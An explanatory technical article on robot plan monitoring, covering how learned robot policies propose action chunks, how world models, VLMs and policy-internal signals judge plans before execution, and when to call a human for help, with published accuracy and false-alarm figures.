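# Judging a robot's action plan before it runs, and calling a human when the plan looks bad

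## What does it mean to judge a robot's plan before it acts?

Plan monitoring means checking a robot's next movements before the robot makes them. It matters most for robots that run a learned policy, a neural network that turns what the robot senses into actions and has usually learned to do so from recordings of people performing the task. Engineers don't write those actions themselves and can't tell from inspecting the network what it will output next. A second program, the monitor, therefore scores each proposed plan and lets the robot go ahead, stops it, or calls a person. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods of scoring robot behaviour, including monitors of this kind.

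In *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm has to serve a cup of water to a guest. The arm might take the cup by the handle, grip the rim with its fingers in the water, or knock the cup over. The paper's system, FOREWARN, examines such plans before the arm moves.

### Policies, chunks and plans

The arm in that experiment ran a diffusion policy, a design from Chi, Xu and colleagues' *Diffusion Policy* (2023) that borrows its method from image generators. The program starts with random numbers in the shape of a movement sequence and cleans them up in rounds, each time subtracting what a neural network estimates to be noise:

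$$A_{k-1} = \alpha\,\bigl(A_k - \gamma\,\hat{n}(A_k, O, k) + \sigma\,\xi\bigr)$$

Here $A_k$ is the action sequence with $k$ rounds left, $O$ holds the latest observations, $\hat{n}$ is the network's noise estimate, and $\xi$ is a set of fresh random numbers, scaled by $\sigma$. The constants $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ follow a fixed schedule. On a real robot, ten rounds took about a tenth of a second.

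A vision-language-action model (VLA) is the other common kind of policy. *ActionCache* (2026) describes the usual design as a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, with an "action head" that converts the VLM's internal representation into movements. Many recent action heads, like diffusion policies, produce these movements by refining random noise. *ScaleVLA* (2026), which scales the design to 552 billion parameters, refines the noise in four steps and predicts 16 actions at a time on a standard set of test tasks. A VLA receives the user's instruction, but the diffusion policy in the cup experiment received only camera images and the arm's position, so nothing in its input indicated that a guest would drink the water.

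Both kinds of policy emit actions in blocks, which roboticists call action chunks. One reason is speed. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) explains that one slow pass through a large model then covers many control steps. Chi and colleagues give another reason, which is that a policy that drew each action separately could start around one side of an obstacle, switch to the other side at the next step, and jitter between the two. Chunking may be unnecessary, since *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports matching its performance by other means in simulation and on real robots. Chunking is still convenient for a monitor, because it provides a block of future actions to inspect.

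An action plan is the whole sequence the policy proposes to execute next. It may be a single chunk, several chunks joined together, or, in systems that plan at a higher level, a list of task steps. In the cup experiment, the plan was 64 actions, a little over four seconds of movement.

A policy can produce a good plan or a bad one from the same camera view, mainly because it starts from random noise. When a robot must push a T-shaped block from below, its arm can go round the block to the left or to the right, and Chi and colleagues show that repeated sampling gives both routes about equally often. For the cup, Wu and colleagues trained the policy on 50 demonstrations that grasp the handle and 50 that grasp the rim with a finger against the inner surface. Each new draw of noise may lead to either grasp, or to an imperfect copy that misses the cup. *SentryVLA* (2026) likewise observes that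 a VLA's sampled candidates can differ in quality even when the image, the instruction and the robot's state are identical. *$\Delta$ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts generation from the robot's recently executed actions instead of noise, so samples from a policy built that way may differ too little to be as useful to a monitor that relies on comparing them.

### What makes a plan acceptable

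A plan can be "acceptable" in three senses here. It may achieve the task, do no harm, or match what the user wanted. If a robot is bringing a guest a cup of water, gently grasping the handle meets all three criteria, while knocking the cup over meets none. Other plans meet only some of them. A gripper that closes on the air beside the cup does no harm but achieves nothing. A perfect grasp of the handle achieves the task but does damage if the arm sweeps a glass off the table on the way. If the robot carries the cup with its fingers in the water, it delivers the cup without breaking anything, but the guest will not want to drink. Wu and colleagues classify this last case separately from outright task failure, as behaviour that does not fit the setting or the user's preferences.

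Whether a plan is acceptable can depend on the user's request, even when the robot, the cup and the policy stay the same. In a second version of the task, the instruction mentioned that the handle had oil on it, which made the handle grasp unsafe and the rim grasp correct. Without a monitor, the policy met the first request in 30% of trials and the second in 50%. There were few trials, so the gap could be partly luck, but it is in the direction one would expect if the definition of success changed while the robot's movements stayed the same. A monitor therefore needs the request as well as the camera image to judge whether a plan is acceptable.

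Wan and colleagues sort robot-scoring methods by whether they measure task success, safety, human preference, progress towards the goal, or quality of execution, such as smoothness. A high score on one of these is weak evidence of a high score on the others. A monitor that has learned to predict whether the cup will leave the table should accept the plan with fingers in the water, because the cup will still leave the table. When a developer reports that a monitor catches bad plans, readers need to know which sense of "bad" the test used. Wu and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the robot completed the task in the way the user preferred, which combines task success and human preference in one number.

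### Before, during and after the movement

Much work on robot failures analyzes them after they happen. A VLM can caption the video of a failed attempt with a description such as "the gripper hit the rim," which helps whoever has to repair the policy or its training data. Other methods monitor the robot while it moves. Wu and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which a fast detector flags anything unusual and a slower VLM assesses whether it matters. They object to the timing of both approaches, because even monitoring during execution can't detect a failure until it has begun, which may be too late when the robot is handling a full cup.

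Judging the plan beforehand avoids this, but the monitor has to judge something that has not happened yet. The plan lists only gripper positions, not what will happen to the water. Many monitors therefore use a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot would observe if it carried out given actions. FOREWARN does this and has a VLM describe the predicted outcome in words before judging it. Other monitors skip prediction and examine the policy's internal signals or check the plan against written rules.

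A plan short enough for good control can be too short for a monitor to judge. Chi and colleagues varied how many actions the robot executes before it looks again and found eight steps best for most tasks, because a robot committed to more steps reacts too slowly to surprises. But Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) note in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that over very short stretches, the outcomes of different chunks of actions are often impossible to tell apart. For example, a hand that has moved two centimetres towards a cup could be going for the handle or the water. They therefore build a longer plan by alternating between the policy and a world model. The policy proposes a chunk, the world model predicts what the camera would show at the end of it, and the policy proposes the next chunk from that predicted image, until the sequence is long enough to judge. The drawback is that each prediction depends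 on the one before it, so errors can carry forward.

A robot's actions still need checking after its plan has been approved. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which describes a scheme for supervising robots at run time, distinguishes whether the initial plan was permissible from whether its execution remains permissible as conditions change. It gives the example of a person walking into the workspace partway through, which no check of the original plan could have covered.

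### The best of six can still be bad

Much of the machinery for judging plans was built for a different job, policy steering. The robot samples several plans, a verifier compares them, and the robot executes the preferred one. Wu and colleagues drew 100 plans for each decision and merged them into six. If $R(a)$ is the verifier's score for plan $a$, steering picks

$$a^\star = \arg\max_{a \in \{a^1,\dots,a^K\}} R(a),$$

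while a monitor that can call for help has to ask whether $R(a) \geq \tau$ for some threshold $\tau$. The difference is larger than it looks. Add the same amount to every score and the choice of $a^\star$ stays the same, but a plan that fell short of $\tau$ may now pass. Scores that are good enough for ranking may be useless as verdicts. And $\arg\max$ always returns something. If all six plans end with the cup on its side, steering selects the most graceful way of tipping it over.

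*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports that in simulated manipulation tasks, a robot that always executed the candidate action with the lowest predicted chance of failure succeeded 87.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the policy alone. Roughly one task in eight still failed. We can't tell from this figure how often every candidate was bad and how often the score ranked the wrong one first. In either case, ranking alone gives the robot no reason to stop. The same failure score can raise an alarm, but only if it is compared with a fixed threshold.

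A verifier that is allowed to refuse may still choose a bad plan. The steering prompt in an early version of Wu and colleagues' paper told the VLM to reject all six behaviours if none met the goal, but they still listed detecting that situation as future work. Yuan and colleagues added an explicit "none of the above" option and found that a VLM with uncalibrated confidence may pick one of the faulty plans anyway.

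The opposite mistake is to call a person because of one bad plan. Yuan and colleagues criticise earlier systems that predicted a single future for the robot and asked for help if it looked poor, even though another plan drawn from the same policy might have worked. When a plan is rejected, the system should first draw another. If the policy keeps producing plans that would fail, it is incapable in the sense used in this field, and a person has to supply what it lacks. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a similar limit in safety, where choosing among actions or blocking the unsafe ones cannot cover every situation, and at some point the system must change the task plan itself.

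### Missed failures and false alarms

A monitor's verdict on a plan is accept, reject or unsure. The verdict is wrong if the monitor accepts a plan that would have failed or rejects one that would have succeeded.

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects, or is unsure and escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan is acceptable** | Correct: the guest gets the water | **False alarm**: a good grasp is held up, perhaps while a person looks at it |
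| **Plan is unacceptable** | **Missed failure**: the robot puts its fingers in the water or spills it | Correct: the robot stops before it touches the cup |

A monitor can avoid all false alarms by accepting every plan, or avoid all missed failures by rejecting every plan, so a single accuracy figure can hide a useless monitor. In Wu and colleagues' tests, one comparison system judging ways to pick up a bag of chips rejected every acceptable plan but still scored 60% accuracy because most of the plans were bad. The wording of a prompt can also affect the balance between the two errors. Their prompt asked the VLM to label a plan "normal" or "abnormal" without being overly conservative, which can reduce false alarms at the risk of more missed failures, and it included no option for uncertain cases.

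The meaning of a published true positive rate depends on which plans the paper counts as positive. Wu and colleagues count acceptable plans as positive, so a rate of 0.80 means a false alarm on one acceptable plan in five. In a paper that counts failures as positive, the same rate would mean that one failure in five goes undetected.

The table also can't show plans made from ambiguous instructions. If the user says "put the block in the hole" and there are two holes, a plan to use the left one is neither acceptable nor unacceptable until the user says which hole they meant, so asking them is hard to call a false alarm.

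### From "This one?" to a call for help

Robots were asking people for clarification before diffusion policies existed. In 2017 a team at Brown University under Stefanie Tellex built one that measured how certain it was of an instruction. MIT Technology Review's *This Robot Knows When It’s Confused and Asks for Help* describes someone asking it for a wrench when two lay close together. The robot pointed at one and said, "This one?" It did not assess whether it could pick the wrench up. KnowNo, a later system in which a language model plans in text and asks the user when it is unsure, has the same limit. Yuan and colleagues point out that it assumes the robot can carry out whatever plan it settles on.

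Other researchers have the robot call a human when failure is likely. Wan and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, which requests a human operator when the situation is unfamiliar or likely to end badly, within a budget of interventions, and Sirius-Fleet, which uses world models to predict failures across a fleet of robots. Robots that predict failure and ask for help therefore predate the 2025 FOREWARN paper. The paper added a verdict, with a reason in words, on whether a particular plan matched what the user had asked for. Most of the paper is about steering, but in a supplementary experiment the system judged plans one at a time. Wu and colleagues remark that this opens up "potential future directions for soliciting supervisor assistance", though their system never called a supervisor. A year later Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, two of whom had worked on FOREWARN, connected verdicts to requests for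 help.

The policy proposes a plan, and the monitor scores it using the plan and its context (the camera view, the goal and usually the instruction). A threshold turns the score into a verdict. The better systems set that threshold on held-out examples, for instance by conformal prediction, which keeps the average error rate at or below a chosen level. If the verdict is reject or unsure, the robot needs a response. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* lists pausing, stopping, returning to a safe state and escalating to a human decision. Yuan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of request for help. The robot asks for a clarification, which the user can give in a sentence, if the instruction is ambiguous, and for an intervention, in which the person takes over or corrects the movement, if the policy is incapable.

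The last question is whether help can still do any good. *RESCUE* (2026) measures this by saving the complete state of the robot and its policy at points along a run, returning to the state in which a monitor raised its alarm, and trying each available intervention from there. It then estimates the chance of finishing the task within the remaining budget and the expected cost of doing so, including resets, delays and retries. An alarm that correctly predicts failure can still fall short on this test if nothing the person could do at that moment would save the task, or if stepping in would have a higher expected cost than letting the robot carry on.

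## Can a monitor judge a plan by predicting its outcome?

In small tests, a monitor that predicted outcomes judged about three-quarters of plans correctly, or slightly more. Wu and colleagues had FOREWARN judge 20 plans for picking up the cup and 20 for picking up a bag of chips. It was right on 33 of the 40 with instructions used in training and on 30 with new instructions. These numbers come from a supplementary experiment, and the paper's main experiments help explain the errors.

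### From gripper positions to a verdict

FOREWARN uses a world model to predict a plan's outcome because VLMs are poor at interpreting robot actions. VLMs learn from text and pictures, which don't resemble a table of 64 gripper positions.

The world model is DreamerV3, an existing design that Wu and colleagues trained on their own recordings. An encoder $E$ compresses the current camera images and the arm's position, together written $o_t$, into a few hundred numbers called the latent state. A dynamics network $f$ takes a latent state and one action and outputs the next latent state:

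$$z_t = E(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_{k+1} = f(\hat z_k, a_k)\ \text{ for } k = t+1, \dots, t+63$$

The camera contributes only to the first state, and each later state depends on the prediction before it. The network $f$ gives a range of possible next states, but Wu and colleagues keep only the most likely one, so each plan has a single predicted future. A grasp that would slip one time in three can therefore have the same predicted future as one that never slips.

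The dataset for each task contained 100 human demonstrations and 230 attempts by the policy itself, some of which failed. The model trained on 300 of these recordings, and the other 30 were kept for testing. The failed attempts matter because a model trained only on successful grasps has little basis for predicting a failed one. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels, so few pixels show the point where a finger meets the cup.

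The VLM is Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters. Its vision component normally turns a photograph into tokens, the units of input that a language model processes. Wu and colleagues replaced that component with the world model. They kept 16 of the 64 predicted states because neighbouring states hardly differ. They also added one linear layer that converts each state into a token, so the VLM never receives a picture of the predicted future.

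To teach the VLM what the new tokens meant, Wu and colleagues wrote a sentence describing each recorded stretch of movement, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle". They then fine-tuned the VLM to produce these sentences from the predicted states, changing about 0.27% of its parameters and leaving the world model unchanged.

To judge the plan, FOREWARN queries the same VLM again, giving it the sentence it just produced and the user's request. The sentence about a handle grasp is the same whether or not the handle is oily. Only the second query takes the oil into account, so the request can change without retraining.

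### Choosing one of six plans, or judging one

For steering, the second query lists descriptions of six plans and asks which one, if any, best fulfils the task.

For monitoring, the query contains one description, which the VLM labels "normal" or "abnormal" with a one-sentence reason. Along with the warning against being overly conservative, the prompt instructs the VLM to use "abnormal" only if the description states a failure or clearly goes against the goal, and not to infer consequences beyond those described.

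The two prompts set different standards. Suppose a plan's description is "the robot grasps the cup", with no mention of where. Under the steering prompt, the VLM can prefer another plan whose description mentions the handle. But the plan should pass under the monitoring prompt, even if the fingers would end up in the water, because nothing in the description is wrong.

Both prompts also instruct the VLM to assume that the robot's actions will match the description exactly, so the second query cannot detect errors in the world model or the description.

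### How accurate are the descriptions?

Wu and colleagues tested the descriptions on 30 recorded attempts per task and judged for themselves whether each description matched what the robot had done. They compared FOREWARN with four other setups.

| Model and its input | Correct, cup | Correct, bag |
|---|---|---|
| FOREWARN: predicted latent states | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| FOREWARN given latent states from the true future images | 0.92 | 0.78 |
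| GPT-4o: true future images | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o: images decoded from the predicted states | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned Llama without a world model: current images, plan as text | 0.37 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o, a general-purpose VLM from OpenAI, was wrong about half the time even when it received images of what had really happened, so prediction is only part of the difficulty. The model must also recognise contact between small parts, such as whether the fingers are inside the cup, and GPT-4o often got this wrong. The comparison favours FOREWARN, though, because its VLM had trained on hundreds of labelled examples of the same two tasks and GPT-4o had trained on none of them.

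The last row is better evidence for the world model. That system used the same Llama model and the same hand-written sentences, but it received the plan as a column of numbers and had to predict the consequences itself. It was correct about a third of the time. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned it at lower numerical precision and with different training settings, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

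### When the instruction changes

Wu and colleagues then let each system steer the robot for ten trials per task. FOREWARN succeeded in 75% of trials on average, compared with 25% for the policy alone. They repeated the test with new instructions, in which the cup's handle was oily and the robot had to hold the bag as stably as possible. The original bag instruction was to touch as little of the bag as possible, to avoid crushing the chips. FOREWARN again succeeded in 75% of trials.

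One competing system was an ordinary success classifier. It received the same predicted states as FOREWARN and had learned from labels marking whether each recorded attempt succeeded under the original instruction. With that instruction, it matched FOREWARN at 75%. With the new instructions, it fell to 5%, far below the 45% that the policy reached alone.

The classifier did worse than random guessing. It had learned to favour handle grasps and had no input for the instruction, so it kept favouring them after the handle had become the wrong place to hold the cup.

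Supplying the instruction is not enough either. Wu and colleagues trained another VLM to go straight from the predicted states and the instruction to a list of acceptable plans, without producing a description first. Its success rate fell from 60% to 35%. They conclude that the description lets the VLM apply its general knowledge to a new request. With ten trials per task, chance could easily explain the difference between 75% and 60%, but not the difference between 75% and 5%.

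The test was still narrow, because both new instructions concerned where the robot holds the object, which is what the training sentences describe. If a user asked the robot to move slowly because the cup was full, a description of the grasp would not mention speed, so the second query would lack the information needed to judge the plan.

### Verdicts on single plans

The supplementary experiment used the monitoring prompt. The comparison systems were again a success classifier, a VLM that answered yes or no directly from predicted states, and the fine-tuned Llama without a world model. The table shows missed failures as a share of unacceptable plans and false alarms as a share of acceptable ones. Each cell lists the result for the original instructions, then the result for the new ones, both averaged over the two tasks.

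| System | Accuracy | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOREWARN | 83%, 75% | 11%, 22% | 24%, 27% |
| VLM, predicted states straight to a verdict | 80%, 28% | 20%, 65% | 18%, 75% |
| Success classifier | 85%, 23% | 7%, 70% | 24%, 88% |
| Llama without a world model | 63%, 58% | 25%, 5% | 62%, 88% |

When the instructions stayed the same, FOREWARN had no advantage over the classifier, so a factory robot that always does the same job may not need a VLM to judge its plans. Under new instructions, the classifier accepted most of the bad plans and rejected nearly all the good ones, as it had in steering. The Llama model without a world model missed few failures, but only because it described almost everything as a failure.

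The results differed between the tasks, which the averages don't show. On the bag task, the published rates correspond to FOREWARN accepting 3 of 13 bad plans under the original instruction and 3 of 12 under the new one. On the cup task, it accepted none of the bad plans under the original instruction and 20% under the new one. The zero may be unreliable, because the rates imply that 10 of the 20 cup plans were acceptable in FOREWARN's test but only 9 and 8 in the tests of the two other VLM systems, although the paper describes a single set of plans.

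The bag examples show the verdicts at their best. The user wanted a stable hold, and FOREWARN judged three plans. It described the first as a grip along the edge and rejected it because it "may not provide a stable hold". It described the second as a grip near the centre and accepted it. It also rejected the third, which would have missed the bag. A person who received the first verdict would know what was wrong with the plan and could disagree with the verdict, whereas the classifier outputs only a 0 or a 1.

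FOREWARN's VLM gives its verdict as one of two words, without a score, so an engineer cannot make it stricter or looser by adjusting a threshold. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy's later system adds calibrated uncertainty to this kind of steering.

### Where the errors come from

Wu and colleagues also tested FOREWARN's components separately. The world model's prediction was right for 80% of cup plans and 75% of bag plans. The descriptions were right for 90% and 70%. The final judgement was the most reliable component. It was right for 100% of cup plans and 85% of bag plans under the original instructions, and for 90% and 85% under the new ones.

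The paper names the world model as the main source of failure and points to the small training set. The world model does have the lowest average, at 78%, but the descriptions are only two points better, and for the bag they are worse.

The test on 30 attempts also counts against the paper's explanation. When FOREWARN received latent states from the true future images, its descriptions improved by only two or three points, so better world models would help, but perhaps less than the paper suggests.

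A wrong prediction doesn't always produce a wrong verdict. FOREWARN's verdicts were right for 90% of cup plans under the original instruction, although its world model's predictions were right for only 80%. If the world model predicts that the gripper will miss the cup when it would knock the cup over, the plan is unacceptable either way, but the supervisor would get the wrong explanation.

### The cost in time

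FOREWARN took 3.7 seconds to judge six plans. The world model took 0.1 seconds, the six descriptions took 1.3, and the final choice took 2.3. The version without a world model took 22 seconds, partly because it processed each image as many tokens, whereas FOREWARN used one token per predicted state.

A plan takes only slightly longer to run than to check, so a robot that stopped to check each one would stand still for almost as long as it moved. Such pauses may be tolerable for serving water, but they rule out tasks that require the robot to react quickly.

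A monitor can judge a plan much faster if it checks only where the gripper will go. Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, use a VLM once, at the start of the task, to mark a path for the gripper on an image of the scene. Their system, VERITAS, then samples five action chunks at each decision, projects the gripper positions in each chunk onto the image, and executes the chunk that stays closest to the path. The comparison takes less than a millisecond.

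In 50 real trials on each of four tasks, VERITAS raised the success rate from 34–42% to 56–60%. Individual tasks improved by 16 to 26 percentage points, although the paper's text gives an average of 35%. A learned value function, which estimates how promising an action is, reached 44–48% on the same tasks.

VERITAS has no world model, so its score doesn't measure what happens to the objects. A gripper can follow the path to the cup perfectly and still put its fingers in the water. The path also stays fixed for the whole task, which Zhang and Shah expect to cause trouble where the scene changes quickly. VERITAS uses the distance only to rank its five candidates, so it always executes one of them.

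### Scoring the next block of actions

Many robots run a policy that proposes one action chunk and executes it, with no alternatives to compare. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, built a monitor for this case. Before each chunk runs, a world model predicts its result from the recent camera images and the proposed actions. A second network, the detector, turns the predictions so far into a failure score between 0 and 1:

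$$s_t = D(\hat z_1, \hat z_2, \dots, \hat z_t), \qquad \text{alarm if } s_t \geq \delta_t$$

Here $\hat z_t$ is the predicted latent state for the chunk proposed at step $t$, and $\delta_t$ is a threshold that varies during the task. Zhang and colleagues set this threshold by conformal prediction on held-out successful runs.

The detector uses the whole sequence because a single image can be ambiguous. An object on the table is normal before the robot tries to grasp it, a sign of failure after the robot tries to lift it, and normal again once the robot has put it down.

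The training labels take little work to produce. A person or a simulator records only whether each run eventually succeeded, and every moment in the run gets that label, so nobody has to write descriptions or mark when things went wrong. But the monitor's output includes no reasons, and the labels determine what counts as failure, as they did for Wu and colleagues' classifier.

Zhang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. Guessing gives 0.5. *Foresight* scored 0.94 on simulated tabletop tasks of about 250 steps, 0.80 on tasks of about 1,500 steps, and 0.78 on household tasks of about 8,600 steps, where the best competing monitor scored 0.64. For every method, they report the score at the alarm setting with the best cross-validated result, which probably makes all these figures somewhat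 optimistic.

For real robots, *Foresight* reports a different measure, ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Its monitor's ROC-AUC was between 0.79 and 0.93 with three policies on a small arm and one on a larger arm. It had the highest ROC-AUC in three of the four cases, but in the fourth it reached 0.79 while a simpler detector of unfamiliar situations reached 0.82.

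These results concern whole runs. Zhang and colleagues take the highest score in a run and check whether the run failed, so an alarm can be correct even if the chunk proposed at that moment was fine. They come closest to testing single plans with a version of the detector that scores each prediction without the earlier ones. This version did fairly well on the short simulated tasks, with a ROC-AUC of 0.88, but on real robots it scored between 0.50 and 0.59, hardly better than guessing.

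Part of the reason may be that every chunk of a failed run is labeled "failure", though the first several can be good. A detector that considers one chunk at a time cannot tell which of these chunks were good. *Foresight* gives stronger evidence that predicted outcomes help detect a run going wrong than that they can determine whether a single plan is acceptable.

How well a detector transfers also depends on the robot policy it was trained on. A detector trained on runs of a policy called π0.5 transferred well to another called ACT, with a ROC-AUC of 0.94, but one trained on ACT scored 0.56 on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because π0.5 sometimes recovers from its mistakes. In one task, the robot should pick up a toy lion and then a banana. If ACT misses the lion, it tends to fail, whereas π0.5 may take the banana and come back for the lion. A detector trained only on ACT may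 treat that recovery as a failure. If a team upgrades to a policy that recovers from more mistakes, the old monitor may therefore raise more false alarms.

### When the prediction itself is uncertain

Earlier failure predictors often needed either dense human labels or a way to detect unfamiliar situations. Wu and colleagues place *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) in this group, along with the fleet-monitoring system Sirius-Fleet. To detect unfamiliar situations, engineers don't have to collect failures. They can train a world model on normal runs only and treat its uncertainty as a warning.

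Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, tested this on a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. Their world model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the next latent state. The warning score is the average standard deviation:

$$u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i$$

Training on normal runs makes $u$ small in familiar situations, but $u$ tends to be larger in unfamiliar ones. Ward and colleagues raise an alarm when a smoothed version of $u$ exceeds a threshold set using other normal runs. The model has only about 570,000 trainable parameters because it uses a pretrained image compressor from NVIDIA.

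Ward and colleagues trained and validated the model on 83 normal runs, then used 7 to set the threshold and 16 to test it. The test runs included 7 normal runs and 9 failures, mostly dropped cables. Averaged over repeated reshufflings of the normal runs, the monitor classified 88% of the normal runs and 95% of the failures correctly. With seven normal test runs, each counts for 14 percentage points, so the 88% in particular is very rough. A technician steered the robot remotely in all these runs, and Ward and colleagues leave learned policies to future work.

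In one failed run, the score rose sharply while the grippers still seemed to be holding the cable, before it fell. This would give a supervisor useful early warning. But the score also rose during harmless aborted grasps, because these were rare in the training data. Ward and colleagues warn that a change in background colour could also cause a false alarm. Uncertainty measures how unusual a situation is, so it can miss a familiar movement that is wrong for the user. For example, a rim grasp that puts the robot's fingers in the water would raise no alarm if rim grasps were common in the training runs.

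Ward and colleagues also tried a second score, the difference between what the model predicted and what happened next. Its overall accuracy was 88%, compared with 92% for the first score. More fundamentally, it can't be used to judge a plan in advance, because it can't be computed until the robot has moved.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) compared several scores from one world model and favoured a third kind over both prediction error and uncertainty. It argues that uncertainty doesn't account for what the robot actually reached, and that prediction error may penalise a valid movement because it differs from the single predicted endpoint. The choice of score can therefore matter as much as the world model.

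The surgical study also found that the detector kept much of its ability without action information. This is useful for spotting failures on video but a concern for judging plans. A detector that works nearly as well without the proposed actions is mostly judging the current scene, so it could give two different plans in the same scene much the same score.

### Can failure still be avoided?

A predicted outcome covers the next few seconds. An arm swinging towards a glass may not reach it before the plan ends, but may already be moving too fast to stop. A cup that tilts a little during the plan, on the other hand, may still be easy to set upright. In both cases, latent safety filters estimate whether the robot could still avoid failure after the plan ends. Wan and colleagues class these filters among monitors that use a model's own signals, in this case learned reachability.

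Reachability has an exact definition. Let $m(z)$ be a safety margin that is negative when state $z$ counts as a failure, and let $f$ be the world model. The value of a state is then

$$V(z) = \min\Bigl\{\, m(z),\ \max_{a} V\bigl(f(z,a)\bigr) \Bigr\}$$

The maximum picks the best next action, and the minimum keeps the worst margin along the way. If $V(z)$ is negative, the robot has already failed or will fail whatever it does. A monitor can predict the states a plan passes through and reject the plan if any of them has a negative value.

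Engineers have long used such calculations to avoid collisions, where the margin is the distance to an obstacle. Spilled water is harder to express as a distance. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, whose 2025 paper Ward and colleagues cite, extend the method beyond collisions by working in a learned latent space. An error in either the world model or the learned margin can then make a doomed state look safe.

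Unlike a plain prediction of failure, the value indicates whether a human can still help. If the estimate is correct, a negative value means that an operator who takes over the same arm has no action left that would prevent the failure, so the monitor has to call while the value is still positive. But a positive value means only that some safe action exists, and the policy may never propose it.

### Do newer models judge outcomes better?

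In *Foresight*, Zhang and colleagues compare two recent world models on the same simulated tabletop tasks. Cosmos-Predict2.5 generates video, while V-JEPA 2-AC predicts compact features instead of images. With the same type of detector on top, the video generator reached a ROC-AUC of 0.84 and the feature predictor 0.89. Zhang and colleagues think that failure detection doesn't need fine visual detail, which is hard to predict. The gap is modest, though, and the video model's output was compressed to 16 numbers per step while the feature predictor supplied 1,408, so compression may explain the gap as much as the choice of model does.

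There is less evidence for VLMs. *Guardian* (2025) compares models that look at images of a robot's attempt and decide whether it failed. On three sets of real-robot examples, GPT-4o was right 77% to 80% of the time. Cosmos-Reason2, a smaller model meant for reasoning about the physical world, was nearly as accurate on two sets but only 59% accurate on the third. RoboFAC, a VLM built to analyse robot failures, scored between 25% and 54%, so specialised training evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement on robots the model has not seen.

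GPT-4o's results there look much better than its 58% and 43% in Wu and colleagues' test, but the questions were different. Deciding whether a robot picked up a cup is easier than deciding whether it held the handle or the rim, and a monitor has to make the second kind of judgment to respect the user's wishes. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so both sets of figures may understate what current VLMs can do. Greater accuracy would not necessarily reduce the overconfidence that Yuan and colleagues observed.

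Recent monitors do well on real robots when they can watch the movement. In 40 trials of a packing task, *RoboMonitor* (2026) detected 15 of 18 failures, triggered no unnecessary recoveries, and took about 0.2 seconds per check. The robot recovered by itself from 13 of the 15 detected failures. These results can't be compared directly with FOREWARN's because RoboMonitor had images as each failure began.

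*FARM* (2026) explores whether a monitor needs its own large model. It takes a world model already trained for prediction and control, leaves it unchanged, and adds a small network of 33,985 parameters that looks for signs of failure in the world model's internal predictions. If those predictions contain such signs, a robot that already has a world model could get a failure score with very little extra computation. However, the score would not include a sentence telling a supervisor what failure the monitor predicts.

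## What do the policy's own signals reveal about a plan?

The internal values a policy computes while planning often differ when the robot is about to fail. A monitor can read them without a world model and with little delay. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) added such a monitor to two VLAs in *VLA-FAIL*. The time per decision rose from 136 to 139 milliseconds on one and from 77 to 78 on the other, whereas FOREWARN needed 3.7 seconds.

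These signals mostly show whether the policy has encountered similar situations before and whether its plans are stable. A policy can still produce a stable but bad plan in a familiar situation, so the signals need to be tested to see how well they identify bad plans.

### Distance from the training data

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called features, before it produces an output. Seligmann and colleagues take the features just before a VLA's last layer and measure how far they lie from the features that the training data produced. They first run the policy over its training data, which takes about an hour for one task. For each position $s$ in the action chunk, they record the features' mean $\mu_s$ and their covariance $\Sigma_s$, which describes how the features vary together. The score for a new observation $o$ is

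$$d(o) = \max_s \; \bigl(f_s(o)-\mu_s\bigr)^{\top}\, \Sigma_s^{-1}\, \bigl(f_s(o)-\mu_s\bigr)$$

where $f_s(o)$ holds the features at position $s$. The expression inside the maximum is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data hardly varied. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 2 adds 4 to the score when that feature's standard deviation is 1, but 400 when it is 0.1.

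A VLA's features also depend on the random noise from which it starts each plan. Seligmann and colleagues therefore compute the score with the same noise sample every time, so that only the observation can change it. Six plans drawn from one camera view then all get the same score. The score is available before the robot moves, but it rates the scene, so the monitor can't use it to accept one of those plans and reject another.

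Other monitors train a small extra network to recognise familiar observations. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, FAIL-Detect. Its best-performing score, logpZO, uses a network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into standard Gaussian noise. A familiar observation should become a noise vector $Z(o)$ of ordinary length, so an unusually large $\lVert Z(o)\rVert^2$ is a warning that the observation may be unfamiliar.

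Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) use random network distillation in FIPER, the system they present in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. They fix the weights of one network $g$ at random values and train a second network $h$ to reproduce $g$'s outputs on observations from successful runs. The score is the error $\lVert h(o)-g(o)\rVert$, which tends to grow on observations unlike those $h$ was trained on.

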